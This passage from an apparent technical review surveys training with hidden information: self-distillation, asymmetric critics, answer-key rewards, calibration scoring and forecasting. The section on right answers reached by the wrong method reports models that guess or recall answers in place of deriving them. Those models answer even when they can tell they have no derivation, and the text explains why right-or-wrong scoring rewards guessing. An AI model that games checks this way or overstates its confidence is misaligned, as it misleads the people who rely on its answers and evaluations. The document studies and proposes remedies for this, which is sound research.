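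The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule if the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. It measures how much more likely the solution becomes when the attempt continues with $v$. The teacher therefore favours tokens that point towards this particular solution, whether or not they would help a model that has not seen it.

Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.10 at some point. The teacher has the solution, which continues without stopping to reconsider, so it gives "Wait" a probability of 0.01. The gap is ln(0.01/0.10), or −2.3, so training makes "Wait" less likely. If the attempt has gone wrong, the teacher can move directly to the right step because the solution includes it, while the student would have had to stop and look for the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that the divergence between teacher and student at words of doubt was 1.9 to 6.8 times the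 average for frequent tokens.

Robert and Qader suggest this account might predict which hidden texts do the most harm, but say no study has tested this yet. They also describe results by Kaur and colleagues, who found that hidden information lowered the share of points at which the reasoning could change direction. The hidden information reduced the scores of models trained to think at length by up to 17% of their original value, but helped models trained to answer directly, which deliberate less to begin with.

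Self-distillation can also cause losses that don't show up in average accuracy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues, whose work the review also describes, found that it raised Qwen3 8B's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from 71.9% to 73.4%. But it lowered the model's pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is correct, from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became slightly more reliable on problems it could often solve but lost rare ways of solving others.

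The choice of hidden text contributes to the loss of variety in the model's solutions. If nine out of ten correct attempts at a problem use algebra and one uses geometry, a teacher shown a randomly chosen correct attempt will see an algebraic solution nine times out of ten. Each round then makes algebra more common among the attempts that supply the next round's solutions. This model found fewer distinct solutions than one trained with GRPO, but its entropy was higher, so entropy did not reveal the problem.

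### Which hidden text to use

Robert and Qader propose that hidden information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when working alone, as the driver in *Learning by Cheating* could read most of the map from the camera image. They rank kinds of hidden text from riskiest to safest: the final answer, the full solution, full or partial reasoning, plans and hints, lists of criteria for a good answer, and feedback on specific errors. They acknowledge that the evidence for this order is incomplete.

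Yu and colleagues had a strong model teach a weaker one and varied what the teacher saw. Kara and Ersoy used self-distillation and compared showing the teacher the reference solution with showing it a critique written by another model. The critique repeated the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including correct ones, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had made mistakes.

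A third comparison supports the opposite conclusion. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with five kinds of hidden text and tested it on AIME 2024. The table shows all three studies, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Hidden text | Study | Student's score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yu and colleagues | 59.5 | 63.0 with no hidden text |
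| Steps to take, without the calculations | Yu and colleagues | 71.3 | 63.0 with no hidden text |
| Critique of the student's own attempt | Kara and Ersoy | 5.27 points higher | the reference solution |
| Final answer | Shrestha and Tessier | 66.7 | 61.1 with the reference solution |
| Three to five general hints | Shrestha and Tessier | 31.1 | 61.1 with the reference solution |
| Reasoning by the same model that reached the right answer | Shrestha and Tessier | 69.4 | 61.1 with the reference solution |

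Hints worked best in Yu and colleagues' study and by far the worst in Shrestha and Tessier's. Yu and colleagues used a stronger model as the teacher, and their hints set out the steps, while Shrestha and Tessier's hints named only a core idea or a point of caution. Shrestha and Tessier also trained each student only once, and the advantage they found for the final answer over the reference solution is within the margin of error. Still, a 30-point loss from hints does not fit a simple ranking by how much the hidden text gives away.

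A comparison by Hübotter and colleagues suggests that different kinds of feedback complement each other. After 60 steps of training on programming problems, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher saw only the program's output or error message, 42.6% when it saw only a successful attempt by the student, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt.

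### Gains without the right solution

All of this assumes that the student learns from the hidden text. Shrestha and Tessier tested this by removing the text or replacing it with the solution to a different problem.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, that can be turned off. The students always worked with it off, but some had a teacher with it on. Zhao and colleagues had used this pairing in their main experiments, so their teacher had both the solution and longer reasoning as advantages over the student. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

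| Model | Before training | Non-thinking teacher, correct solution | Non-thinking teacher, another problem's solution | Thinking teacher, correct solution | Thinking teacher, no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.6 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.2 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 57.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 32.0 |

Giving a non-thinking teacher another problem's solution worked better than giving it the correct one at every size. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reached a similar result, according to Shrestha and Tessier's survey of related work. One possible explanation, which fits Kim and colleagues' findings, is that an unrelated solution shows what careful working looks like without giving away the answer, so the teacher's predictions still leave room for a search.

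The prompt may also have helped. It told the teacher to "explore different approaches" and not to be afraid to backtrack, whichever solution it came with. No student learned from a teacher that had this instruction but no solution, so the experiment cannot show how much the instruction contributed. The gains over the untrained model in these two columns are also uncertain, because the researchers tested the trained students with a setting that discourages repetition and the untrained model without it. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two solutions.

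When the teacher used thinking mode, giving it the correct solution made no consistent difference to the 8B model but clearly helped the 4B model, and helped the 1.7B model on two of the three competition tests. It did not help any of the models on science questions. Shrestha and Tessier also tested the trained 8B students in thinking mode, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The students' average score over three competitions rose from 62.50 before training to 64.45 when the teacher had the solution and 64.35 when it didn't. Training without the solution therefore produced nearly all of the gain, which was similar to the one first reported for the method.

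*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* found much the same in September 2026. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, training a non-thinking student with a thinking teacher raised the student's score in thinking mode from 53.5 to 56.2, or to 55.4 if the teacher had no solution. The score fell to 50.7 when both student and teacher used thinking mode during training, and to 36.6 when only the student did. The teacher's way of reasoning mattered far more than its access to the solution. Corrections such as "Actually" or "No" appeared in 35.7% of the non-thinking 4B model's answers before training, in 49.9% after training with a thinking teacher and in 21.0% after training with a non-thinking one.

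Shrestha and Tessier also tried to see the source of the learning inside the student's predictions. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities with the solution, $N$ its probabilities without it, and $S$ the student's. Then

$$\log T-\log S=(\log T-\log N)+(\log N-\log S)$$

The first bracket is what the solution adds, and the second is what the teacher would have taught without it. In the 8B model trained with a thinking teacher on mathematics, the change in the student's predictions resembled the second bracket (a cosine similarity of 0.60) more than the first (0.38). Recomputing the first bracket from a different problem and its solution lowered its similarity to the student's change by only about 0.05. So even a student whose predictions shift toward what the solution adds may have learned little that is specific to the problem.

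In these studies, hidden solutions helped the smaller models with mathematics. But the studies also show that a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the student learned anything from the solution. Provodin and colleagues had raised the same doubt about classifiers.

### Keeping the teacher within the student's reach

One family of remedies limits how far the hidden text can pull the student. AR-OPD, which Robert and Qader describe, computes the teacher's predictions twice, once with everything and once with only the first half of the reasoning and no answer. The student's target is

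$$q=p_{\text{half}}+0.6\,(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.10 and the fully informed one 0.01, the target is 0.046, so the student keeps some of its hesitation. The method reduced how often the student took shortcuts by more than 20%. ATESD varies the share of the reasoning that the teacher sees according to how fast the student is improving. It gained between 0.95 and 2.33 points on three sizes of Qwen3. Purified OPSD runs another copy that sees the answer but not the problem, and removes what that copy predicts from the training signal. The student then expressed doubt about as often as it had originally.

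Another option is to keep a reward for correct answers alongside the teacher. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones, where a better-informed teacher can help most. Hübotter and colleagues mixed the two signals on every attempt, which helped their smallest model considerably but slightly hurt larger ones. In *SR-OPSD* (2026), pulling the target back towards the original model improved or worsened performance depending on how the researchers measured the distance between student and target.

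The teacher can also learn to be easier to follow. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) trains one network as both teacher and student at the same time. When the network sees the hidden text, it is rewarded for completing the task and penalized for actions it would be unlikely to take without the text. When it doesn't see the text, it learns from the attempts it made as the teacher. The penalty is similar to the one that made drone teachers point their cameras where they were flying. The hidden text contained only a stronger model's actions, not its reasoning, yet on several tasks for AI agents the method outperformed the usual approach of fine-tuning on full reasoning and then using reinforcement learning.

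Without an answer key, the teacher may be wrong as well as too confident. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) gives the teacher a source document and samples several of its answers to each question. The student learns from these answers only when enough of them agree. This consensus gating filters out unreliable teaching, but the answers can agree because they all rely on the document, so agreement does not ensure that the student can follow the reasoning.

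LEAP, an earlier method for agents that act over many steps, addresses that problem. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) let the student act and then have a teacher with hidden information, such as where the objects are in a simulated household, correct its reasoning and actions. The student trains on the corrections and tries again. The corrections have to make sense given what the student has observed. If the agent is looking for a mug that is in the third cabinet, a useful correction has it search the cabinets in a sensible order. Sending it straight to the third would teach it to guess. According to their analysis, a teacher that uses too little of its hidden information gives poor advice, and one that uses too much gives advice the student cannot follow. Trained this way, a student based on Llama 3 8B came to outperform its much stronger teacher, GPT-4o.

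## Agents scored in training by a critic that sees the full state

The robots, chatbots and self-distilled models described above were all trained to match a teacher's output, and many of their failures came from matching it. Training can also use hidden information without giving the model anything to copy. The model tries its own actions, and a critic that sees the hidden information helps determine how strongly to reinforce each one.

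In actor-critic training, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic is needed only in training. After each action, the training program compares what happened with the critic's prediction. It makes the action more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse, and a larger difference produces a larger change.

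Many tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent's observations do not reveal the true state of the world. The agent must therefore choose actions based on its history, the record of everything it has observed and done. An ordinary critic predicts from the same history. In the asymmetric version, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced to train robots from camera images, the critic receives the simulator's true state but the policy does not.

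### Why the hidden state can be harmless

Write $x$ for the history, $s$ for the true state and $Q(x,a)$ for the average total reward that follows action $a$ after history $x$. Leaving out any discount for delay, the average reward $J$ of a policy $\pi$ rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t Q(x_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change to the network's internal numbers that makes the action more likely, and $Q$ is the weight on that change. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that the weight can come from a critic that sees both the history and the state. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, its value equals the ordinary one:

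$$Q(x,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,Q(x,s,a)$$

The policy does not see the state $s$, so given the history $x$, its choice of action $a$ is independent of $s$. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ also depends only on $x$ and $a$. Replacing $Q(x,a)$ with $Q(x,s,a)$ therefore changes individual updates but not their average.

The doctor example shows how training with this critic differs from copying an expert who knows the type of infection. If the infection is bacterial, antibiotics are worth 1, withholding them 0, and testing first 0.9. If it is viral, antibiotics are worth 0, withholding them 1, and testing first 0.9. Averaged over the 70% chance of a bacterial infection and the 30% chance of a viral one, antibiotics are worth 0.7, withholding them 0.3, and testing 0.9, so the critic leads the policy towards testing. A clone of the expert would instead learn to give antibiotics 70% of the time and withhold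 them 30% of the time. It would never learn to test, because testing is not the best action for either infection.

The extra information can also make training less noisy. Suppose some patients are so ill that they score badly whatever the treatment. A critic given only their symptoms predicts too high a score, so training makes the policy less likely to choose whichever treatment they received. Adding the severity of their illness to the critic's input lets it predict the low scores, which then no longer change the policy.

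This benefit is not guaranteed. For example, a model that cannot order tests might prescribe antibiotics 90% of the time and have only one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of prescribing. The variance of its updates is about 2.3 times as large with a perfect critic that knows the infection as with a perfect critic that knows only the symptoms. The infection determines which treatment is right, so the rare decisions to withhold antibiotics produce large updates in opposite directions for different infections.

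Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps the critic learn. A critic that sees only the history has to learn how to summarise a long record, while the state is already a summary of what matters. They doubt that the state helps by being more informative, since the ordinary value already contains everything needed for the gradient.

### A critic that sees only the state

Pinto and colleagues gave their critic the state instead of the observations. A critic that sees only the state is generally biased, because the state does not include what the agent knows about the world.

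Suppose the model orders the test for 10% of patients, treats them correctly afterward, and prescribes antibiotics to the rest without testing. The usual measure of surprise after an action is the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next moment, minus its estimate for the present one. Standard training adjusts the critic until the surprise averages zero in each state. A critic that sees only the infection then settles on 0.99 for a bacterial infection and 0.09 for a viral one. Testing a patient does not change the infection, so the critic gives the same estimate before and after the test, and the surprise after ordering it is just the penalty of 0.1.

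| Surprise after | Critic sees the state only | Critic sees state and history |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, infection bacterial | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Testing, infection viral | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| Testing, average | −0.10 | +0.18 |
| Antibiotics without a test, average | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The state-only critic rates prescribing at once above testing, so training makes the model test even less. The critic that also sees the history can account for the result having arrived and the right treatment that will follow. In this example, the state-only critic would rate testing higher only if the model already tested more than half its patients.

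Adding "result on file" to the state would solve this case, but Baisero and Amato's proof is general. Two histories can leave an agent with the same beliefs about the state and still lead it to act differently. Their true values then differ, but averaging the state-only values over those beliefs gives the same result for both. If the agent has memory, the critic usually has no fixed value to learn, because a state's value depends on which histories happened to lead to it in recent training data. The bias disappears if each observation reveals the state completely. Pinto and colleagues' robots nearly met this condition because their cameras had a clear view of the whole workspace, which may explain why the method worked for them.

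Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory or a search for information, with 20 training runs for each method. In Heaven-Hell, one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and the agent must visit a priest at the end of another corridor to learn which is which. In Shopping, the agent has to ask where an item is, remember the answer and go there to buy it.

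| Task | Critic sees history | Critic sees state | Critic sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | failed | failed | solved |
| Shopping (two sizes) | learned | slow, with a worse result | learned faster or better |
| Car-Flag | failed | learned | learned |
| Cleaner | learned | learned, then collapsed | learned |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | learned | failed | learned |

At the fork in Heaven-Hell, the state-only critic estimated the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs estimated a higher value after the visit.

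### Choosing what the critic sees

Developers rarely have the full state outside a simulator. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic doesn't need it. If $h$ is any signal that depends on the current state, a critic that sees both $x$ and $h$ leaves the average update unchanged, by the same argument as before. The signal can even be the action a fully informed expert would take. The critic then uses that action to judge the situation, and the policy never has to imitate it.

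However, the critic's extra information must not depend on what the policy does next. If the critic saw whether the patient was later cured, it could predict the score exactly. Its prediction error would then always be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

A harmless signal may also be useless, so Ebi and colleagues propose two tests of whether one is worth having.

- Before training the agent, collect episodes with any policy, even a random one. Predict both the eventual reward and the signal from the history and action, and check whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains something about future reward that the history does not.
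- Train one critic with the signal and one without, and compare their errors on episodes held out from training.

They tried both on an artificial task in which five numbers describe each state. The agent sees the first two, but the reward depends almost entirely on the last two. The table shows p-values averaged over ten runs and a measure of the total reward during training, in thousands. A low p-value is evidence that the signal is useful.

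| Critic sees 1, 2 and | p-value, test before training | p-value, test of trained critics | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 0.438 | 0.801 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.397 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 108 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 110 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 107 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.106 | 0.120 | 111 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 123 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 119 |

Both tests identified the best signal. Adding number 4 alone improved the critic's predictions but barely changed the reward, so better prediction does not always lead to better behaviour. Ebi and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features can do harm. The gap between 123 and 119 is weak support for this, since the reward varied by about 18 between runs.

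On twelve benchmark tasks, critics given a well-chosen part of the state often did as well as or better than critics given all of it. The full-state critic did poorly on Concentration, a task from the POPGym collection, perhaps because so much of the state was irrelevant. For the six POPGym tasks, though, the researchers reported only the best of the signals they tried, which makes their method look better. On Repeat First, one of these six tasks, the ordinary critic with no hidden information did best.

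### How much experience the method needs

An update that is right on average can still take a very long time to produce a good policy. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, argued that the plain method, even with the unbiased critic, can need a number of training episodes that grows faster than any fixed power of the task's size. They considered tasks whose observations are at least somewhat informative. If $b$ and $b'$ are two probability distributions over states, and $Ob$ and $Ob'$ are the distributions over observations that they produce, the condition is

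$$\|Ob-Ob'\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1$$

for some $\gamma>0$. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies it with $\gamma=1/2$.

Their argument links the number of episodes a method needs to the computation it does in each one. The plain method updates the policy only at histories it has visited, so it does a modest amount of computation per episode. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) had shown that finding a good policy for such tasks takes more than polynomial time, even for a planner that knows all the rules. The plain method must therefore use an enormous number of episodes.

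However, Golowich and colleagues' proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and OpenAI released a refutation the same month. Cai and colleagues' proof has therefore lost its premise. The plain method may still be inefficient, and a weaker assumption might restore the result. The refutation also doesn't make planning easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) gives a planning algorithm for a broader class of tasks, but it still takes quasi-polynomial time, which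 grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

Cai and colleagues' own method comes with a guarantee that does not rely on the hypothesis. It uses the simulator's states to learn a belief function $b(z)$, which estimates the probability of each state from a short window $z$ of recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy for every possible window at once, including windows that no episode has visited:

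$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid z)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid z)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,Q(z,s,a)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update uses the critic's values averaged over the possible states, so the policy does not have to average them through repeated experience. The method needs only polynomially many episodes, though its computing time is still quasi-polynomial.

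The guarantee requires informative observations in the sense above, a long enough window, exact states during training, and few enough states, actions and observations to list in a table. In tests on random tasks with two or three states, the method earned the most reward from the fewest episodes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that scaling it to the large problems where researchers use neural networks would take considerable engineering.

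### Critic or teacher?

Cai and colleagues also showed that copying an informed teacher is enough when the agent's history always determines the true state. The student can then learn to reconstruct the state and act as the teacher would, with polynomial amounts of experience and computation. Copying earned the highest average reward in each of eight small tasks of this kind. Its narrowest lead over the plain asymmetric critic was 3.33 to 3.25, and its widest was 6.44 to 5.33. When the history doesn't always determine the state, the imitation gap can remain however much data the student has.

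In many real tasks, the observations nearly reveal the state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied simulated walking and running from camera images. They compared copying a fully informed teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning that had no hidden information, so their results bear only indirectly on asymmetric critics. Copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors. In their theoretical model, copying stays competitive if each action has a predictable effect, but randomness can leave the student with errors that training cannot remove. Adding motor noise while training the teacher sometimes made it a better teacher, probably because its actions then changed less abruptly from one state to the next.

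Song and colleagues regard asymmetric critics as necessary when the agent has to act purely to gain information, as in Heaven-Hell. But unlike a teacher, a critic does not spare the model the search for good behaviour, because it can only evaluate what the policy tries.

The two approaches can also be combined. *PTLD* (2026), a study of robot hands with touch sensors, trained the policy with an asymmetric critic and added a penalty that pulled the policy's internal summary of the situation towards the critic's. In simulation, this single stage of training did about as well as the usual two stages, in which a student learns to estimate an informed teacher's internal summary.

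### When the reward is wrong

The proofs concern the gradient of whatever reward the designers chose. If the designers reward the model for agreeing with the doctor who distrusts positive tests in patients with runny noses, the policy learns to withhold antibiotics from all patients with a runny nose and a positive test, even when the critic sees which of them are infected. The critic uses that information only to predict the doctor's records more accurately.

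## Answer keys and later events as rewards

A policy rewarded for agreeing with a doctor's records learns her mistakes along with her medicine. The reward can come instead from an answer key, or from a record of what later happened. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the standard way of training language models to reason, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a question, reasons in writing and gives an answer $y$. A program compares the answer with the key $y^*$, which the model never sees, and returns

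$$R(y,y^*)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }y\text{ matches }y^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the model on these scores. The method suits questions with short answers, such as a number or a name. Hidden unit tests can score programs, and other models can grade answers too varied for a simple comparison.

Training without a teacher reinforces whatever leads this particular model to the right answer, rather than a better-informed teacher's style. This can include trying several methods and checking the result, habits that self-distillation tended to suppress. The model also can't raise its reward through tone or agreement, as it might with a human annotator, because the program only checks whether the answer matches. But the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or guessed it, and whether or not it was sure.

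### Why guessing pays

If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of matching the key, answering earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the key. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date earns about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

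When a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, GRPO treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If eight attempts at a question include one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average score is 1/8. The lucky guess is 7/8 above the average and each of the others is 1/8 below it, so training makes "I don't know" less likely along with the wrong answers.

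The delivery chatbot described earlier would change in the same way. When trained to imitate the employee, it was right 52% of the time. If it were rewarded for naming the right day, it would tell every customer "Tuesday" and be right 60% of the time. It would also stop asking customers for details, unless asking led to a right answer later in the chat.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. The designer picks a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays on average if

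$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but that would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and one with a 75% chance scores 0. "Tuesday", with a 60% chance, loses 0.6 on average, so the chatbot should say it doesn't know.

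"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the confidence threshold in each question, because a model that has to guess the penalty for a wrong answer cannot know when to abstain. It also recommends applying this rule in established benchmarks, not just in special hallucination tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks models by these scores favors models that guess, even if the training reward does not encourage guessing.

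### Paying for accurate confidence

The threshold rule only teaches a model whether to answer at a given level of risk. A model that states its confidence as a number lets each reader decide. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As a reward, the Brier score $(q-c)^2$ enters with a minus sign, and its average is

$$\mathbb E\big[-(q-c)^2\big]=-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

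The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $q=p$, so the best report is the true probability. For "Tuesday", stating 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average, while stating 100% loses 0.40.

On its own, however, this reward has a loophole. The leftover loss $p(1-p)$ also vanishes when $p=0$, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore add the Brier term to the reward for a correct answer:

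$$R=c-(q-c)^2,\qquad \mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

When the model reports its true chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model earns the most on average by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, answering "Tuesday" with an honest confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a certainly wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0. Under this score, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns more on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

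They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the answer key often depended on text the model did not have. The table also gives averages over six other datasets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

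| Training | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other datasets, correct | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

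The second row helps show whether reasoning training causes confident errors. On HotpotQA the calibration error, 0.37, equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed full confidence every time, and the two figures also match on the other datasets. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, with figures that fit an average stated confidence of about 93%, so training on correctness did not create the problem. It reduced errors on the trained task but not on the others, and removed the little doubt the model had expressed. Telling the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

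Other evidence generally supports this, with some exceptions. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. Reasoning training often made models worse at this. But Damani and colleagues also cite studies in which reflection improved calibration, and the open model OLMo 3 7B, described earlier, refused slightly more requests for biographies after reinforcement learning.

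*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward, which has a weakness on hard questions. The average reward is $p^2$, so raising the chance of a right answer, $p$, from 5% to 10% gains only 0.0075. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about news events, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They found that this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, so they combined the two. Adding another full point for a right answer would increase the gain in the example to 0.0575. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was also better calibrated on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. An earlier version of the paper reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

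### Right answers by the wrong method

A model's stated confidence does not show how it reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of models flagged solutions that replaced an essential step of the derivation with a search, a guess or a remembered result. It flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection written by experts), but 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model.

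In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content, 81% by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the percentage matched, without calculating the percentage for any other salt. In a mathematics problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched.

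Ren and colleagues count both as shortcuts, but they are not equally risky. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the primes are right, but the salt could have been wrong. The flagged share therefore measures how often models avoid the skill a problem was meant to test, which matters for benchmarks, but it only partly measures how often they are right by luck.

On 293 solutions that human experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but that holds only where shortcuts are common. If the same error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions used one. The low shortcut rate on textbook problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there. The experts also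 found that about 3% of the problems they sampled had either an impossible premise or a wrong reference answer, which a model would have to reproduce to earn the point.

Some of the score depended on shortcuts. Three models attempted the hard problems with and without an instruction that forbade shortcuts and allowed the models to give up. With the strictest version of the instruction, the models gave up on 22.5% of problems, up from none, and the share of answers marked correct fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share that were both correct and soundly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So the models could often detect when they had no derivation, but they answered anyway under the ordinary prompt.

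Why they do so is less clear. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the cause is reinforcement learning on final answers, under which guessing and checking always beats giving up. The arithmetic of this incentive supports the conjecture, but they did not train any models to test it. In their comparison of successive versions, however, the flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. If newer versions had at least as much of this training, something else must have offset its effect.

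### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

When a question is about the future, nobody knows the answer when the model responds, so there is no informed expert to imitate. The best possible answer is often a probability well short of certainty. To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers usually train on past events that happened after the model's original training data ends. The model sees news from before a cutoff date and states a probability $p$. The reward is $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error $(p-y)^2$ is called the Brier score, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

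Language models were initially worse than people at forecasting. In 2024 figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best model without access to the crowd's forecasts scored 0.136 on the ForecastBench benchmark, where lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The price of a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens serves as the crowd's probability. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

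| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model forecast better than o1 but much worse than the market. It could still have made money because its errors differed from the crowd's. Simulated bets costing $433 returned a profit of $52, almost all of it on questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 cents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that forecasters trained on generated news questions have also not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

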